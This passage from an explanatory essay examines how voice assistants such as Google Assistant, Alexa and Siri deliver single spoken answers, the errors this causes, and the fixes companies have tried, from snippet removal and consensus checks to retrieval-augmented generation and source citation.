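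If people really behave this way, they mostly use the single spoken answer where it can do little harm. But three-quarters of this small group had a degree, and all of them knew a researcher was watching. People probably check less than they say they do. Nobody reported stopping at Google's AI Overview, but in browsing data from Chapekis and colleagues, people ended their session after 26 per cent of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 16 per cent for other pages.

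Alexa did not make its answers easy to check. It usually named its sources, which was somewhat useful, since 11 people thought the sources were poor. But five complained about "learn more" links that were broken or led to generic Amazon pages. Most of the native English speakers ignored Alexa's voice and read the answer on the app's screen.

### The case for a single spoken answer

In a Search Engine Land article, Danny Sullivan describes standing at his open fridge while his guinea pig squeaked for a treat, and wondering whether it could eat grapes. To look up the answer, he would have had to close the fridge and find his phone or computer, so he asked the Google Home in his kitchen.

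Someone with the fridge open or dough on their hands may not go and search at all, so the realistic alternative to one spoken answer is often a guess rather than a results page. In the 2019 survey, 74 per cent of smart speaker owners said they used the speaker while doing household chores in a typical week and 66 per cent while cooking, though many were no doubt playing music. Ma and Liu (2020), in *Challenges in Supporting Exploratory Search through Voice Assistants*, also list walking, cycling and driving as times when looking at a screen is inconvenient or dangerous.

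Some people always find the results page hard to use. People who struggle to read can't rely on ten written excerpts to guard against a wrong answer. Ma and Liu, who worked at Google, cite a study in which low-income, semi-literate women preferred to search by voice, while men still preferred text. Blind people can use a results page with a screen reader, software that speaks the text on the screen, but they have to listen to the headings and links one after another, so it takes them much longer to go through the alternatives that a sighted reader sees at a glance.

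Many questions also have a short, settled answer, so a second source would only repeat the first. Sullivan criticized featured snippets, but thought Google might drop them from typed searches, where people can compare ten results, and still read one answer aloud to people who asked by voice.

Sullivan added that a spoken answer is helpful "when it's correct". The argument from convenience depends on that condition. He asked about feeding grapes to a guinea pig because he didn't know the answer, so he couldn't have recognized a wrong one.

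### One source or several

*Presenting Web Search Results over a Speech-Only Channel with Minimal Cognitive Load* (Versteeg and Hauff, 2020) directly tested whether listeners want more than one source. The study, a bachelor's project at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, recruited 40 native English speakers online and kept 21 after removing people who had technical problems, ignored instructions or didn't finish.

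Each person put questions to three simulated assistants. One gave a short answer from a single source, another used a single source in a question-and-answer format, and the third combined several sources. In half the stages, listeners also had to click on a red dot whenever it appeared, to imitate being busy. In two stages the answers were written in advance, on the Hubble telescope or tunnel disasters, and in the other two they came live from Bing. Listeners rated each assistant from 0 to 100. Averaging the published ratings for each stage gives:

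| Stage | One source | One source, question and answer | Several sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared answers | 66 | 69 | 52 |
| Prepared answers, with distraction | 67 | 61 | 50 |
| Live answers | 37 | 29 | 31 |
| Live answers, with distraction | 42 | 37 | 25 |
| All stages | 53 | 49 | 39 |

Overall, listeners liked the assistant with several sources least, and the difference is statistically significant. But its replies averaged 1,091 characters, compared with 218 and 247 for the other two, and often took most of a minute to hear. We therefore can't tell from the test whether listeners disliked the use of several sources or the length. A fairer test would compare two sentences from one source with one sentence from each of two sources. Listeners also disliked shorter replies that used several sources, but Versteeg and Hauff had only five of these.

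The paper concludes that listeners preferred one source in all circumstances, but in the third row of the table, the assistant with several sources scored slightly higher than one of the others. The content of the answers seems to have mattered more than the number of sources, since ratings for the plain single-source assistant fell by about 30 points when it switched from prepared answers to live ones.

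In the error detection experiment by González and colleagues, by contrast, a fair number of workers asked for more than one source. They earned money by catching mistakes, while the Delft listeners only had to say how satisfied they were. Satisfaction ratings don't reflect errors that listeners miss. Readers in Bink and colleagues' medical experiment were as confident after a false snippet as after a true one, and would presumably have given both a good rating.

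### Questions with no single best answer

Ma and Liu contrast "How tall is the Eiffel Tower?" with a request for cheap things to do in Paris with children. The request is an example of exploratory search, in which people are still working out what they want. No single reply is correct, and reading out the top result hides the options the person needed to see. Even a plain question can have more than one correct answer. Versteeg and Hauff point out that "how far away is Paris" could call for a distance by road, a driving time that depends on the traffic, or the length of a train journey.

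A question about a rumour, such as "Was the 2020 election stolen?", has one right answer, and a listener who hears it needs no alternatives. The list of results is useful there only in case the snippet is wrong. But the family going to Paris, or someone considering an electric car, needs to hear the alternatives, so one excerpt is not enough even if it is accurate.

In a position paper with no experiment, Ma and Liu suggest that an assistant could ask about budget, dates and location before it replies. Each question and response would take time, which people with busy hands have little of. Ma and Liu note that nobody had measured how much longer this takes by voice than by tapping a screen.

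They also suspect that people expect more of an assistant that seems human, forgive its mistakes less easily and may never try the same kind of task again after it fails. That would make the usage surveys harder to interpret. German users may have asked about decisions less often than about the weather because they had little need for such advice, or because they had tried it and got a poor answer.

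## Attempts to make single spoken answers safer

Google, Amazon and Apple have tried several fixes, from deleting a snippet after a complaint to replacing the whole system with one that writes its own replies. Most of these fixes have a drawback for users, usually that the assistant no longer gives some useful answers. The companies have published little about how well any of the fixes work.

### Removal after a complaint

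The simplest repair is to delete a bad snippet after someone reports it. According to Search Engine Land, The Outline found that a report through the "Feedback" link could take effect within a few days. If many of a website's snippets break the rules, Google stops showing any snippets from that site. The coup answer would fall under a current rule that lets Google remove an unsupported claim presented as fact if it accuses people of "serious malevolent acts".

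Removing a snippet does users little harm, because the rules apply only to the snippet and the page stays in the ordinary results. But everyone who asks before the removal hears the bad answer, and the snippet often stays up until somebody complains. Sullivan observed that people who ask leading questions may not complain if they like the answer. They also seldom try the opposite search, he added, so they don't discover that Google would have returned an answer supporting the other side just as readily.

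Google tried a spoken alternative to the on-screen "Feedback" link in an experiment that put AI-written answers on some Nest speakers. According to Google's help page, users could say "Hey Google, unsafe" and then describe the problem. This is much more convenient, but listeners still have to suspect that something is wrong before they would report it.

### Sullivan's proposal and Google's defence

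In his 2017 article, Sullivan suggested that Google could stop showing snippets for typed searches and keep them for spoken ones. He argued that Google has no particular need to raise one answer above the others on a screen, and that people might think more critically about the ten results without a snippet.

The proposal to remove snippets from the screen would probably have helped readers, since many people in Bink and colleagues' medical experiment believed a false snippet even when it appeared above a balanced list of results. But it would not have helped listeners, and it could have harmed them by reducing the number of errors reported to Google, which Sullivan didn't discuss. Many of the complaints that protect listeners come from readers, who can only report snippets they see.

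Sullivan joined Google in October 2017 and wrote its defence of snippets three months later, according to 9to5Google's *Google launches Search ‘explainer’ series, previews planned Featured Snippets updates*. In the post, Google defended keeping snippets for both typed and spoken searches. It argued that the vast majority worked well, citing its usage statistics, its quality raters and an outside test by Stone Temple that found 97.4 per cent accuracy.

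The 2.6 per cent figure covers Knowledge Graph facts as well as snippets. Database facts are usually more reliable, so the rate for snippets alone may be higher. Even if it were the same, 2.6 per cent of roughly 750 million snippets a day would be about 20 million flawed answers. The real number depends on how closely the test questions resembled what people ask.

Google also said that after the coup answer it had given its raters more detailed examples of hoaxes, unsupported conspiracy theories and other low-quality pages. The raters' work helped its software recognise searches that tend to bring up such pages, and Google might show no snippet for those searches. This is a better fix than removing bad snippets because it can work before anyone complains. Google did not say how many bad snippets it had prevented.

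### Restricting the sources

Sullivan also suggested that Google vet the websites that could supply spoken answers, as it did for Google News, or require a minimum level of authority. That would have excluded Secrets of the Fed, the site behind the coup answer, but not *Slate*, the source of the answer about Donald Trump's mental health.

Restricting a voice assistant's sources can fail even when the company has good ones. Amazon told *The Washington Post* in 2023 that Alexa drew on "Amazon, licensed content providers and websites like Wikipedia". Axios' *Scoop* (2024) lists Reuters, the Associated Press, *The Wall Street Journal* and *USA Today* among Alexa's news sources. Yet Alexa quoted Rumble on the 2020 election. A list of approved news sources protects listeners only if the software can't fall back on the open web when the list has no match.

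A good source doesn't help if the software picks the wrong sentence from it. Full Fact would pass almost any vetting, but Alexa still attributed false claims to it.

Restrictions narrow the range of answers an assistant can give. A strict list might contain nothing on whether guinea pigs can eat grapes, a question where a wrong answer could harm the animal.

### Checking an answer against other pages

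In August 2022 Google announced that it was using a model called MUM (Multitask Unified Model) to check a snippet's "callout", the word or phrase in larger type above the excerpt, against other high-quality pages. For a question about how long sunlight takes to reach Earth, the callout was "8 and ⅓ minutes". The model could detect that pages agreed even when they used different words.

This consensus check comes closer to testing truth than the other repairs to the snippet system, because it measures whether good sources agree as well as whether a passage matches the question. But it covers only the callout, the short fact Google puts in large type, and many misleading excerpts don't contain such a fact. Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google was not using consensus to rank the pages themselves. Google wrote that callouts had "meaningfully improved" but published no error rates.

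A simple calculation shows where such a check would help most. Let *R* and *W* be the numbers of right and wrong answers before the check, *t* the share of right answers that other pages confirm, and *f* the share of wrong ones that they confirm. If the software keeps only confirmed answers, the ratio of right to wrong becomes

$$\frac{R'}{W'} = \frac{R}{W} \times \frac{t}{f}$$

The numbers below are illustrative. They assume that good pages confirm far fewer of the right answers about a new rumour, because hardly anyone reliable has written about it yet:

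| | Ordinary questions | New rumours |
|---|---|---|
| Right and wrong answers before | 950 and 50 | 500 and 500 |
| Share of right answers confirmed | 90% | 30% |
| Share of wrong answers confirmed | 10% | 10% |
| Right and wrong answers after | 855 and 5 | 150 and 50 |
| Error rate among answers given | 0.6% | 25% |
| Right answers withheld | 95 | 350 |

The check removes nine-tenths of the errors and a tenth of the right answers for ordinary questions. For rumours, it removes more than two-thirds of the right answers, and a quarter of the remaining answers are still wrong. Copying between websites also makes the check less reliable. The false claim about presidents in the Klan had already spread from one website to another, so software that treated the two sites as independent would have counted the copy as confirmation. Limiting the comparison to high-quality pages reduces this problem,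 though good publications sometimes repeat one another's mistakes too.

### Withholding an answer to a false premise

The same update dealt with questions based on false premises. Google's example was "when did snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln". The snippet had given the correct date of Lincoln's assassination, implying that Snoopy had killed him. Google trained its systems to detect such questions and showed 40 per cent fewer snippets in these cases.

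Of every 100 such questions that produced a snippet before the update, about 60 still did afterward. Google did not report how many of those 60 snippets were misleading, or how many sensible questions lost a useful snippet. The Snoopy question is an easy case because nobody has written seriously as if its premise were true. "Why are they spraying aluminium in the sky?" is harder because believers have written pages that accept the premise and answer the question.

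If Google Assistant had no snippet to read out, a listener might get no answer. The most helpful reply would correct the mistake in the question, for example by explaining that John Wilkes Booth shot Lincoln and that Snoopy is a cartoon character. Software that only reads out excerpts can't give this correction unless somebody has published it.

In the same month, Google extended its warnings about weak search results. It already told people when a topic was changing too fast for reliable information to have appeared. Now it also showed the message "It looks like there aren't many great results for this search" when it had little confidence in the results as a whole. This warning would have suited the coup question, which people were asking within a day of the accusation that started the rumour. Google described the warning only for the results page, but a speaker could read it aloud in about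 three seconds, then offer to read the best passage anyway.

### Refusing to answer

Amazon made a narrower fix to the election answers. Alexa declined the questions that The Washington Post had reported, but other wordings still produced claims of fraud. Blocking particular questions is quick to set up and silences few good answers, but it can miss many of the dozens of ways people can ask about a stolen election.

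Amazon could have blocked the whole subject, but that would have stopped the accurate answer that cited CNN as well as the Rumble one, and people with doubts about the election would not have heard a correction. The assistant could instead recognise the subject and give the same checked reply to every version of the question. Someone would have to write these replies and keep them up to date, which is practical for an election but not for every rumour.

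Refusals can also be mistakes. Android Authority reports that Google had to reduce how often its newer speaker assistant wrongly replied, "I couldn't find any recent news". Offering links instead of an answer also annoys some people. "If I wanted to look something up I would do it myself," one iPhone owner complained on Apple's support forum, in *Siri only providing web links instead of answering questions on iPhone* (2025). One complaint doesn't show how common this annoyance is, but it does show why a company might prefer to risk an answer.

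### Naming the source and admitting doubt

Amazon defended its handling of election questions partly by saying that it names its sources, so that customers would "know exactly where election information is coming from". This leaves listeners to judge whether a source such as Rumble is reliable.

Sullivan thought "According to" was too weak a warning. He suggested two alternatives, which he did not test: "Here's our best guess. According to…" and "We're not sure if this is correct, but according to…". Either wording would make it clearer that the company's software had chosen the passage and might have chosen badly.

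Either wording, if used before every answer, would have the same weakness as the disclaimer that Potthast, Hagen and Stein proposed. A selective warning would be more useful. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and warns listeners only about the 100 it is least sure of, which include 30 of the wrong ones. Then 30 per cent of the answers with a warning would be wrong, compared with about 2 per cent of the rest. In the experiment by González and colleagues, a spoken confidence figure helped people judge answers for much the same reason.

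Google's 2018 post also suggested a way to handle near-matches, such as the sundial answer. Google already labelled some snippets with the question they answered, and was considering doing so more often. It would have put "How did Romans tell time?" above the passage about sundials. A speaker could do the same by saying, "I found an answer to a similar question." This is among the easiest fixes, and it addresses a common fault, but Google proposed the labels only for screens and wasn't sure that people needed them.

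In the Nest speaker experiment, Google played a chime before each answer that a language model had helped to write. The chime did not indicate whether the answer was right. On the help page, Google told users to double-check these answers and wrote that they "should not be attributed to Google", although users start the assistant by saying "Hey Google". Google was far less cautious when advertising its later speaker assistant. In *100 things to try with the new Gemini for Home voice assistant*, it compared the assistant to having "thousands of experts sitting in your living room".

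### A second view, a follow-up or a screen

Google's other plans in 2018 came closer to restoring the missing results. It had started letting people choose between snippets when the right answer depended on their situation, as with call forwarding, which varies by phone network. It also planned to show several snippets at once, and thought this might eventually help with the contradictory answers about reptiles as pets. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Google Multifaceted Featured Snippets Focuses On Multi-Intent Queries* covers the first version, which handled questions that could mean more than one thing. Google planned to extend the feature to people looking for guidance.

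These designs were for a screen. A smart speaker could also ask which phone network the user is on, but this would add one exchange to the conversation.

Newer speakers make it easier to ask follow-up questions. The Google Home Speaker's microphone stays open briefly after a reply, so the user doesn't have to repeat the wake phrase (Chen and Alexander, 2026, *Meet the new Google Home Speaker, built for Gemini*). A listener could ask whether anyone disagrees with the answer, but most won't unless it already sounds doubtful, and the reply comes from the same assistant.

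The most direct fix is to add a screen, which can show sources and alternative answers together, though its usefulness depends on what the company displays. *Gemini on Nest Hub redesigns weather and other knowledge answers*, by Li, describes new "visual cards" that accompany weather forecasts and general knowledge answers on Google's smart displays, which are speakers with a built-in screen. If a card only repeats the spoken answer, the user can reread it but can't compare it with other answers.

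### Assistants that write their own replies

The newest assistants make a bigger change by using large language models, usually combined with search. The software finds relevant passages and passes them to the model, which writes a reply based on them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and they call tying a reply to retrieved material "grounding".

Amazon announced Alexa+ in February 2025 and wrote that it had built new systems to ground the assistant's answers (Amazon, 2025). It also reported partnerships with the Associated Press, Reuters, *The Washington Post*, *Politico* and other publishers, plus more than 200 further outlets. Alexa+ uses articles licensed from these partners for its spoken news summaries, according to Amazon's *What Is Briefing with Alexa+?*. Amazon doesn't explain how Alexa+ chooses among the outlets, or what it uses for questions outside the news.

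Alexa+ repeated no falsehoods in NewsGuard's speech audit. The licences may be part of the reason, but the audit can't separate the effect of the sources from that of the model or its safety rules.

Google is replacing Google Assistant with Gemini for Home, which it began releasing to American households in October 2025. Households that switch can't go back, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*. Google invites people to ask about almost anything but doesn't describe how the assistant picks its sources. Its "response filtering" limits who can hear answers on sensitive topics, which protects children and guests from unsuitable material but not from false information. In Gemini's separate phone and web apps, some replies have a "Sources" button and others have no links, according to Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps*.

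Apple (2026) says the rebuilt Siri gets current information from the web and generates an answer from it. Apple developed the underlying models with technology from Google's Gemini, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27*. The new version is an optional beta, and Apple's *iPhone User Guide* includes instructions for returning to "Siri Classic". Apple showed TechRadar that the new Siri "always shows its sources" as links on the screen. But Siri also replies aloud through earphones and in cars, where the user may not be able to look at the screen.

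| Assistant | Sources the company describes | Sources on a screen | Sources named aloud | Disagreement reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa+ | Licensed news outlets; others unspecified | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gemini for Home | Not stated | Some replies in the separate Gemini apps | Not stated | Not stated |
| Rebuilt Siri | The web | Links with answers | Not stated | Not stated |

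The last two columns reflect what Amazon, Google and Apple tell customers in their announcements and guides. The assistants may well name a source or mention a dispute in some replies, but the companies don't promise that they will. The older Google Assistant was better in this one respect, because it included "According to" as standard in every snippet it read aloud.

### What combining several pages fixes

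A model that reads whole passages can correct several faults of the old format. It can use a fact check's verdict along with the claim and report that the claim is false. If nine pages agree and a tenth contradicts them, it can leave out the tenth or mention the disagreement. It can also reject a false premise in its own words, as Alexa+ often did in the NewsGuard audit, even if no page contains the right sentence.

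The user still hears one reply, and a model can introduce mistakes that appear on none of the pages. For example, one recipe might say to roast a chicken for an hour in a hot oven, and another for two hours in a cooler one. A model that mixed them up might recommend one hour in the cooler oven, which could leave the meat undercooked. Both recipes are right, so checking the quality of the sources would not catch the mistake.

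A composed answer is also harder to trace. A listener who doubted an old spoken excerpt could probably find the page by searching for a few of its words, but the wording of a composed answer may not appear anywhere else. If the assistant names three publishers at the end, the listener doesn't know which of them supplied the doubtful sentence, or whether any did. Asking "Where did you get that?" may help if the software has kept a record of the passages it used and doesn't just name a plausible source.

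An early test of the new Siri shows how a visible source can help a user spot a mistake. In iDrop News' *Siri Finally Grows Up*, a writer in Toronto describes asking about the public library's rules on food and drink. Siri's answer was right only by coincidence, because it had used the rules of nearby university libraries. Links under each paragraph gave the writer a clue, which he could easily have missed if he had asked while driving. As in the Roman sundial example, the software answered a slightly different question from the one asked. This was the first test version, so the released one may do better.

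In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) tested whether information about sources helps people choose between composed answers. Twenty-one online workers compared pairs of written answers and said which they trusted more. The researchers had deliberately made one answer in each pair worse. The workers then saw the same pair with an explanation. Some explanations listed the supporting passages, others linked each statement to its source, and others warned that an answer covered only one aspect of the topic. Workers preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without an explanation and 165 of 300 with one.

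The improvement was large, though workers still didn't choose the better answer in 45 per cent of comparisons. They switched from the worse answer to the better one in 27 cases when statements were linked to sources, compared with 23 for lists of passages and 19 for warnings about coverage. These differences are too small to show which explanation is best, especially since six workers supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. Some workers preferred a weaker answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice.

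Łajewska and Balog's test showed two answers side by side as text, so it may exaggerate the benefit for somebody who hears only one. A link read aloud after every statement would be too tedious to listen to. The warning about incomplete coverage would be easier to adapt to speech, for example as "This answer gives one side, and other sources disagree." But they knew which answers were incomplete because they had made them that way, while an assistant would have to detect the gaps itself.
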